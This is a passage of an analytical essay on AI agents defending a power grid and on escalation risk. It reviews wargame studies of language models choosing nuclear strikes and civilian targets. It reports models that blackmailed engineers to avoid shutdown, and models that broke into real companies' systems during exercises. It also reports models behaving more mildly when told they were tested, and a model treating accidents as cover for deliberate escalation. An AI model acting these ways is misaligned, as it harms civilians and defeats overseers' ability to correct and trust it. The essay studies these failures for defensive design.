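Records of real cyber operations are more reassuring than the games. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued more than 250 publicly known operations between rival states from 2000 onward. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018) and related work, they found that these operations rarely led to a more severe response, and hardly ever to military force. States mostly tolerated an intrusion or responded at a similar level.

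Public opinion follows the same pattern. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans descriptions of attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to support retaliation by force if the attack came through computers. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire.

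A cyber operation can take the place of a more violent response. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off an air strike, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The episode supports RAND's view that losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people. But CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that governments may take more provocative action when they risk no people.

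This evidence covers only operations that became public, and a state may have answered some of them in secret. Few of the operations caused serious physical damage, so there is little evidence about attacks like a blackout during a naval standoff. Still, rapid escalation from hacking has been rare over many years and between several pairs of hostile states, and anyone who predicts it has to explain why.

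Whether this restraint will last depends on what caused it. Some causes have little to do with who makes the decision. Most cyber operations do limited damage, and their secrecy lets the victim's government ignore them without looking weak. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan also point out that hackers need time to get into a network and learn how it runs, so a state often has no suitable reply ready. GPT-6.2 Astra's speed in the British tests suggests that AI is shortening that time.

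Restraint also came from officials who doubted the attribution, argued with their lawyers, waited for the news to change or decided that the matter was not worth a crisis. Kreps and Schneider measured people's attitudes, and software will reflect those attitudes only if its designers build them in. An automated agent allowed to strike back would remove the delay in which most of this restraint took place. The historical record therefore supports keeping people in charge of replies and is poor evidence that automatic replies would be safe.

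In the grid case, even purely protective measures could set off a chain of reactions. Suppose A's agent isolates three substations. B's malware there loses contact with its operators, so the copies elsewhere open backup connections, as B programmed them to. A's agent detects the new activity at twelve more substations, classifies it as the start of a coordinated attack and moves to isolate those too. B's warning software might then classify the wider isolation as preparation for war. Neither side has attacked, but each has stronger evidence of an attack than it had a minute earlier, and both helped produce that evidence. The preset limit on isolation would stop A's agent from going further and bring in the engineer, who could ask whether the new activity was a reaction to the first isolation.

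### Pauses and limits on repeated replies

A should design its agent to consider whether new activity is a response to the agent's own actions. Each new alert should list the agent's actions in the preceding minutes, and the agent should give less weight to activity that began straight after one of them. The adjustment has to be modest, or B could hide a real attack by timing it to follow an isolation.

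A limit on repeated replies is cruder but more dependable. In the growing exchange, where each reply is 1.125 times as strong as the last, suppose A's system may reply only three times before a person has to decide. B's answer to the third reply is then about twice as strong as the act that began the exchange. Without the limit, the strength would double again with every six further replies. The limit should apply per adversary per day rather than per incident, because B can easily make one campaign look like several incidents. For active responses abroad, a limit of one is better still. If the agent has interrupted a server listed in the minister's order and commands resume from elsewhere, the minister's plan has failed, and a person should reconsider it before the agent acts again.

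A pause works best if it stops only actions that reach the other side. A's agent can keep blocking traffic and watching its own network while every measure abroad waits for a person to decide, just as the Chicago exchange kept accepting orders during its pause. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020), Burgess Laird, who also contributed to RAND's report, describes the main danger of a pause. People may see a lull as restraint or an offer to talk, but a system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may treat it as an opening and press harder. This is a serious objection to a pause that weakens a state's defences. It has less force if A's defences stay up, although B's malware could still spread during the pause.

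A could also announce some of its rules beforehand, for instance that its systems never act abroad within an hour of an incident unless a minister orders it. B might try to exploit the hour, but it would know that a sudden disturbance during that hour was probably not A's retaliation. Breaking Defense reported that specialists who played a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution came to a similar view on drones and uncrewed ships. They thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them.

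### Hotlines and incident notices

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace and came down about 124 kilometres from the border, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan's military tracked the flight and made it public the next day. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

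India and Pakistan had a military hotline, and Pakistan complained that India had not used it immediately to warn of the launch. Their 2005 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests did not cover cruise missiles, and an accidental launch cannot be announced in advance. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. If that is right, Pakistani officers reasoned much as Petrov had in 1983. A system that followed the same rule as Deeks's underwater vehicles, to fire at whatever fires, would have fired back before India said anything about the launch.

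The officers were also lucky that the missile carried no live warhead and hit no one, and that India and Pakistan were not in a crisis at the time. If it had struck a crowded town during a standoff, two days of silence would have been very hard to tolerate.

India may have kept quiet while it worked out what had happened, which is understandable, but it should have given notice first. A first notice needs only to state that a launch or an intrusion was unintended, where it is heading and when more information will follow. A should let a duty officer send one without asking ministers to admit fault. If A's agent disrupts a foreign computer without a valid order, the software could alert that officer within seconds and draft the notice, and the officer would confirm the facts and send it.

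B may lie in its notices, for example by calling a real attack a malfunction to gain time. A can guard against this by letting a notice delay its action abroad while keeping its protection at home in place regardless. B would then gain very little by lying, and an honest notice might still prevent a war.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as The New Indian Express reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House as promising a channel "for SI incidents"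 and the Chinese State Council as promising one "for AI incidents". Both terms refer to AI, because "super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for it.

The governments' two sentences about the channel are much vaguer than the headline's comparison to a nuclear hotline suggests, and they do not define an incident. The term might cover an agent that escapes from a company's test, a military system that fires by mistake, or both, and different offices would probably handle the two. For the channel to help on a night like A's, each side would need staff who answer at any hour, understand the technical message and can reach whoever is able to halt the system.

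Each side would also have to answer the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Governments sometimes refuse to talk because a crisis is under way, either to show anger or because they have not yet agreed internally on what to say. If the two sides routinely exchanged test messages and reports of minor incidents, refusal would be less likely, since their staff would already be talking when something serious happened. A's engineers also badly need to know how B's systems behave when they malfunction, and they could learn this from the reports.

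## How language models behave in simulated crises

A's engineers cannot inspect B's software, but they can put their own agent's model into a simulated crisis and record what it does. They have good reason to want the model's judgment, because it can read about context that a fixed rule ignores, such as nine tense days at sea or a conciliatory speech B's foreign minister gave that afternoon. Petrov drew on this kind of context in 1983.

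Most experiments on this question concern war between states, often nuclear war, and hardly any concern network defence. They also measure different things. A model may be slow to escalate but give a different answer each time, or answer consistently until someone rewords the prompt, or do well on all these measures and still choose a legally protected target.

### Willingness to escalate

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, now several generations old, run invented countries. In each simulation one model controlled eight countries for 14 days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored the choices for escalation. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. According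 to a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most erratic model was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replayed the neutral version with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to see whether an ordinary user could make it escalate less. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Having the model write down ways to de-escalate before it chose its actions cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only about 8%.

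They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One model, one peaceful starting point and ten runs per setting are weak support for that conclusion, and the states still grew more hostile as the games went on. The score also counts only escalation, so a state that ignored an attack on itself would score very well. In the grid case, an agent that behaved this way would miss an attack. A could reasonably use the de-escalation prompt when its agent considers any action abroad, and leave it out when the agent decides whether to block traffic.

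In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly.

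Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In open-ended games it was restrained, and it lost every one it played against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, an engineer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without a deadline would have called it safe. A's agent nearly always works under a deadline, so A should test it under deadlines too.

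Payne's software also caused accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through an accident, while Gemini chose it once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a chart of the models' behaviour counts these accidents without indicating that it does. Payne explains the accidents elsewhere in the paper, but the objection is fair because many readers see only the chart. However, on one occasion GPT-5.2 had itself ordered multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

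The models' reasoning about their own accidents is more worrying for A. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that its opponent did not know an escalation had been accidental, and that this "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Alerts to A's duty officer about unauthorised actions should therefore come from the log of what the agent did, and the model should have no control over whether they are sent.

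Models showed more restraint in another experiment, *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which players cannot see everything their opponent does. No losing model launched a nuclear weapon just to prevent a possible enemy launch, which suggests that these models do not strike on suspicion alone. But the game's early-warning signal did not go off in any recorded match, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to an alarm like the one A's agent receives.

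### Different answers to the same question

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for a single decision in each of 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by adding different countries and extra sentences. They put every prompt to every model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

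In the crisis scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model used the weapons in less than 2% of its answers. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options seems to explain little of this inconsistency, because models only slightly preferred particular positions in the list.

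Across the eight models, consistency ranged from 72% of crisis prompts for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

Caution in one kind of decision did not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never chose nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A model that is careful about foreign servers may therefore not be equally careful about cutting off a substation.

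If A's agent behaved like these models, it could recommend waiting at 2:10 and striking at 2:11 based on the same logs. A could run the model five times and call the engineer if the answers differed. Five matching answers would be weaker evidence than five independent judgments, because they could all repeat the same error, as could five alerts from one detection program.

### Wording, country and language

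Jensen and colleagues also varied which country was seeking advice. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of crisis answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines and some deliberately threaten early use. Two governments that bought the same model could still get quite different advice about the same facts.

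Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. Telling the models that the country's survival was in danger and then mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response significantly increased how often three of the eight models chose nuclear options, by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

Changing the language had a much larger effect on some models. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a contest between two invented nations. Each model advised Alpha, the only one with nuclear weapons, and Beta could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians, and it told the model that Alpha's leaders expected to win. In one version, Alpha was already far ahead, so it had no need to launch. Each model answered 30 times in each language.

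| Launch rate when Alpha was already winning | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Prompting in Japanese made both Claude and Gemini more cautious, while prompting in French made Claude more cautious and Gemini less cautious. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. When Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, Claude Sonnet launched in 90% of its Japanese runs as well.

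Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason separately, and found that the language of the reasoning had the larger effect on the launch rate. With an English prompt, the rate was 40% without an instruction on which language to reason in, 93% when the model was told to do all its analysis in English, and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, the rate was 80%.

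Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings associates nuclear weapons with their victims. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data and only one of the 8,646 answers mentioned Hiroshima. A Claude model also translated the prompts, which might have influenced the results, except in the comparison that used the English prompt throughout.

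The size of the effect matters more to A than its cause. A's supplier may have tested the model in English, while A's engineers write instructions in their own language and the malware contains text in B's language. A should test the agent in the languages it will have to handle, and treat a change in the language it reasons in as seriously as a change in its permissions.

### Legal limits

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured which targets models choose. He adapted Rivera's simulation to an air war among six invented countries and ran it 30 times with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The 30 available actions included strikes on five civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and on five "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a port and an electric power facility.

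| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days make at most 252 choices, so civilian strikes were a small share even for Llama. But the law of war forbids all deliberate attacks on civilians, however rare. A dual-use target such as a power station, by contrast, is legally either a military objective or a civilian object, and an attacker who decides that it is a military objective must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. The models routinely chose to strike dual-use targets, and A's own network would be one.

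Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks. The average expected toll of the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. He treats these figures as rough and useful only for comparison, but the upward trend appeared in all three models. This is another reason to limit how many times A's agent may reply before a person takes over.

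Other researchers have tested legal compliance by giving models plainly unlawful orders and counting refusals. A model could pass that test and still pick a hospital from a menu of targets during a long simulation, without any order. A should therefore not rely on refusals. Where A knows that a computer belongs to a hospital or relief organisation, a fixed block that prevents the agent's tools from acting on it is safer than relying on the model's knowledge of the law.

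### How far the results carry over to real crises

Three of these experiments included GPT-5.2. It almost never used nuclear weapons in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, but it launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition in Touchent's experiment. In Payne's experiment, its behaviour changed when it faced a deadline. Because the model was the same in all three, most of the difference must come from the scenarios and settings. None of these rates can be used to estimate what GPT-5.2 would do in a real crisis.

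One reason to doubt the results of simulated crises is that models may recognise a test or a game. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war in order to change another government's policy. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had mattered most to 17 of the models, but after he added the sentence, civilian deaths mattered most to 12.

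The sentence mentions both a test and human values, so Chupilkin cannot say which of them had the effect, and he does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. If the mention of a test was responsible, safety tests make models look milder than they are in use. Calling a scenario a game may make them look more aggressive. Touchent presented his scenario as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Nobody knows the relative size of these two biases. Comparisons within one experiment, such as Japanese against English, are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

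Scenarios can also favour dramatic actions. Half the actions on Drinkall's menu were strikes of some kind, and in Touchent's game launching always won. League and Dawson report that when they staged a border crisis between two nuclear powers, the AI players at first avoided war. This surprised the two researchers, who raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. Researchers who publish mainly the scenarios that produced a war will make models look more warlike than they are. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, describes Payne's study as more carefully qualified than most headlines about it, and considers it too sweeping to claim that the study proves AI will create dangerous new paths to escalation.

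This is probably the strongest objection, but it does not explain why Payne's models used none of their eight options for conceding. The objection also supports withholding active responses from the agent's options until a minister has signed an order, because models may tend to use whatever options they have.

People escalate too, as the players in RAND's wargame did. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and choices that American students had received in four crisis exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on Greenland. In the exercises with a second round, both the students and the models chose more severe actions in that round. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. So models may match people's first choices fairly well and then diverge, which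 would be hard to notice in a short test.

The models' explanations focused mostly on stability and cooperation, even as their actions became more severe. Such an explanation could easily give a tired engineer false reassurance about the action.

Students are poor stand-ins for ministers and officers. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Even if people and models escalated equally, only a minister could be held accountable for the decision to strike.

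Developers have replaced many of the models in these experiments, and none of the experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the British institute's hardest test network. The rates are therefore out of date, and Rivera's are only of historical interest. But Chupilkin's 20 models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both much newer than Rivera's, and a single sentence still swayed them. A supplier that says its latest model no longer has these weaknesses should have to show results for that model.

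### Whether any experiment left the conflict in doubt

At 2:10 a.m., A's agent does not know whether an attack has begun. In most of the experiments, the models were either told whether one had begun or not asked about it.

| Experiment | What it measured | Could the model doubt that a conflict had begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Escalation over 14 days | Perhaps after the opening cyberattack, but the score ignored it |
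| Elbaum and Panter | The same, with calming measures | No, the starting point was neutral |
| Payne | Escalation, bluffing and prediction | Not about the crisis, only about whether a single act was intended |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choices and their consistency | In some scenarios, but it could not ask for more information |
| Touchent | Launch rates by language | No, nine rounds of rising pressure came first |
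| Drinkall | Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets | No, an air conflict was under way |
| Chupilkin | Willingness to start a war | No, the model itself decided whether to start one |
| Solopova and colleagues | Severity, and agreement with students | The exercises involved tension short of war, but did not ask |

The closest match to A's problem is a game in which ChatGPT created the ambiguity and people had to resolve it. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from an institute at George Mason University, describes how ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The officers had to work out whether the platform was civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

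These experiments therefore provide almost no direct evidence about how well a model can tell a gray-zone incident from the start of a war. A suitable experiment would show the model the same commands and logs in two kinds of run, one where an attack follows and one where it doesn't, and count both false alarms and missed attacks. It would also have to offer the options that Jensen and colleagues list as missing from their experiment, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. Those are often the best choices in a real crisis, and leaving them out makes any model look more decisive than it should be.

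### Teams of agents that check less

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one model making one decision at a time. Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, and the Cyber Protection Team that the US Army has mapped out would consist entirely of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running on the same model.

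In the main task, a single agent or a team wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The agents therefore had to choose between missing sick patients and treating healthy ones, much as A has to choose between missed attacks and false alarms.

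With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and only 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others lost 12 to 17. How a model will behave in a team cannot be predicted from its ability or its performance on another task.

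Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the problem largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group tend to leave a task to one another. They had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of the gap in the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the whole cause.

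Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably. Group chats helped some models, but having agents review each other's work did little, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The document alone did not make agents check more, though it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. The safety lead restored the checking.

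A team of agents defending A's network could fail in the same way. Suppose one agent sorts the traffic, another examines the malware and a third isolates substations. Each could do its job properly without any of them detecting that the latest isolation has left a hospital with no backup line. A should make one agent responsible for the state of the whole grid and have it report to the night engineer.

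That agent should have less freedom than the safety lead in the experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that take the initiative outside it can also do harm. Staying within permissions is particularly important when it is disputed whether hostilities have begun. The agent should be able to halt another agent's actions and reverse those that can be reversed, but not to start anything that the rules reserve for a person.

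The study covered only Claude models, working in teams that wrote software and consulting proposals. It is unknown whether a safety lead would help a team that has seconds to respond to an intruder. In the consulting task, the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, which showed a clear gap between teams and single agents, this measure alone made the teams' proposals score better on ethics than a single agent's. A could give its lead agent similar independence by keeping it out of the chain that orders isolations.

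## Writing caution into the system and testing it

A language model's answers can change with the wording of its instructions or the language it reasons in, so A's engineers cannot just tell the agent to be careful and assume that it will be. They have to decide how much of its caution to write into rules enforced by ordinary software and how much to leave to the model's judgment. They then need to test whether each works in situations nobody planned for.

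### Three ways to write the rules

Suppose B's hackers have taken over a computer at the domestic firm that maintains A's protection relays, and the commands at 2:10 a.m. come from that computer. The same connection carries the relays' fault alarms to the control room. Nobody thought of this when writing the agent's instructions.

The simplest instruction is a fixed rule, such as "block any address that sends commands to known malware". An agent following it would cut the connection, and the control room would lose its alarms, as one in Ohio did before the 2003 blackout. The rule does harm here, but it does the same thing every time, and an engineer can predict its effect by reading it. If something goes wrong, engineers can find the faulty line and change it.

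The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early system of this type for armed robots, called the ethical governor, and described it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The governor is separate software between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the robot's weapons. It lets the robot fire only if the robot's orders oblige it to attack the target and neither the law of war nor the rules of engagement prohibits the attack. In one simulation, based on a real event in Afghanistan, a drone finds a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because they are in a cemetery.

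Suppose one of the fighters sets up a mortar among the graves and starts shelling a village. The law would probably allow an attack on the mortar, but a flat ban on attacking cemeteries would still stop the drone. Arkin allowed for this by letting an operator override the governor and take responsibility for it. He had no similar remedy for bad perception, and the ban is useless if the drone mistakes the cemetery for a stony field. He also intended the governor for wars between states, in which orders have already settled who the enemy is, so it has nothing to check when the enemy's identity is in dispute.

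A could instead rank its rules, so that exceptions override the general instruction. The agent would block hostile addresses except those on a protected list, but it would block even a protected connection if somebody was using it to open breakers. This settles the conflicts the engineers foresaw, but they did not foresee a connection that was both vital and hostile. If the relay firm is on the list, commands keep reaching the malware until the first breaker opens, and if it is not, the control room loses its alarms. Exceptions also become harder to check as they accumulate, because twenty rules form 190 pairs that might conflict and 1,140 groups of three.

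The third method is to write down principles and have a language model interpret them. One principle might be "contain the intruder, but never leave the people running the grid unable to see it". A model could respond by filtering out the commands and letting the alarms through, which is a better result than either of the other two methods produces.

The best-known example is the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe it as a 20,000-word account of the model's values, character and ethical framework that plays a direct role in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

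A model guided by principles is less predictable for A than fixed rules would be. The same model might filter the commands on one run and cut the connection on the next. An intruder can also try to persuade it. If B's operators plant a note in the traffic claiming that A's energy ministry is running an exercise, the note has no effect on a fixed rule about addresses, but it may mislead a model that weighs everything it reads.

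### A combined design for the grid case

A can use the model for judgment without letting it act directly. In the design below, the model assesses the situation and proposes an action, and a separate rule layer, written as conventional software, permits or blocks the action. The rule layer takes the conflict status only from the signed record and looks up the permitted responses in A's response table.

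```
status   = verify(latest_signed_record)    # UNKNOWN if missing, expired,

# forged or contradictory
proposal = model.assess(logs, context)     # an action, a target, the reasons
p        = attack_probability(detectors)   # calculated outside the model
rule     = response_table[proposal.action, status]

for measure in active_measures_abroad:     # any one of these ends it
    if expired(measure) or order_withdrawn(measure) or link_lost():
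        stop(measure)

if abroad(proposal.target):                # all of these are needed to begin
    allowed = (status == CONFLICT_CONFIRMED
               and order_lists(proposal.target)
               and commands_resumed(proposal.target)
               and proposal.action == BRIEF_INTERRUPTION
               and interruptions_today == 0)
else:
    allowed = (reversible(proposal.action)
               and p > rule.threshold
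               and within_limit(rule, proposal)
               and not could_cut_power(proposal.target))

if allowed:
    act(proposal, until = now + rule.duration)
else:
    refuse(proposal)
    ask(rule.approver)                     # some actions have no approver
log(status, proposal, p, allowed)
```

At 2:10 a.m. the rule layer treats the missing status as unknown and applies the peacetime rules. It allows a proposal to block the commands. It checks a proposal to isolate substations against the probability threshold and the preset limit. It rejects a proposal to interrupt the foreign server, however strong the justification given for it.

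The functions that decide whether a target is abroad or an action is reversible must use the layer's own lists. If they relied on the model's description, the layer would permit an action on a foreign server that the model had wrongly described as domestic. The probability also comes from outside the model, since a model that is biased toward acting, or has read a forged message, could report a higher figure.

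An action abroad may begin only if every condition holds, and it must end if any one fails, so escalating takes more evidence than de-escalating. This asymmetry has to be weaker at home. If one plausible innocent explanation were enough to reconnect a substation, B would supply one, so an engineer reconnects it after checking a separate instrument. The agent should also keep each measure in place for a minimum time. Otherwise, a probability hovering around the 3% threshold would make it disconnect and reconnect the same substation repeatedly.

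The response table lets the agent delete malware on its own once the malware starts operating breakers, but deletion is irreversible. The rule layer can instead stop the program and move it to an isolated store, which protects the breakers just as well and preserves the evidence for the engineers.

Two weaknesses remain. First, the model may propose nothing while an attack is under way, so the layer needs a few automatic responses of its own, such as blocking commands to known malware. Second, the layer blocks any action that isn't on its list of permitted responses. In the relay case, the model can filter the commands only because somebody put filtering on that list. If the best response isn't listed, the agent has to wait for the engineer, and A will lose some time and perhaps some substations.

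### Whether trained principles carry over to new situations

How much A can leave to the model depends on whether the model's training holds up in situations it did not cover. The most detailed study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), addressed a known failure of older Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

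Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with answers in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and more such data reduced it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not improve results on a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

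Another set of training data resembled the test less but worked better. In these conversations, a human user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on them matched the best result of the direct training with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved the audit results. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was aimed at blackmail.

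Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when they had models read documents about a written specification before the usual training in behaviour. Two models that then received identical training could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. A's supplier could therefore teach a model the reasons for restraint in disputed crises and expect some effect beyond the training examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report that AI agents working as researchers found fixes for ten known failures, such as deception, and that the fixes also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models. Those failures already had public benchmarks, but nobody has published one for telling a gray-zone incident from the start of a war.

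Two details of the blackmail study should worry A. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, apparently because its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character. The training may therefore be less effective if a supplier sells the model to a grid company under a new name and with a military-sounding job description. Kutasov and colleagues also trace the original failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversation, whereas the test involved using tools, as does nearly all the work of A's agent.

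Anthropic's later assessment is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were reporting exceptions and also found that most of the obvious kinds of training generalized badly. Their evidence comes mainly from small and medium-sized models and three kinds of dilemma. Lindsey, who works on explaining what happens inside the models, had seen several more months of the models' behaviour in practice.

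Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but later models still broke into real companies' systems during security exercises in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents, all in tests from one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

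TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company's system after recognising that it was probably real. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failings in the company's own operational security and to two faults in the models. The models explained away evidence that contradicted what they believed about the simulation, which is a form of motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

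The models were running without the filters that normally block hacking, so the incidents do not show how often a released product would do this. They do show that the models' character training was not reliable on its own. They also closely resemble the grid case. Somebody gave the models a false but authoritative statement about their situation, and at least one model continued after it had good reason to doubt the statement. A's agent should stop and ask if its status reads "conflict confirmed" but it finds signs that the foreign server belongs to a clinic. A can require this in the rule layer for the signs it can list, but has to rely on the model for the rest.

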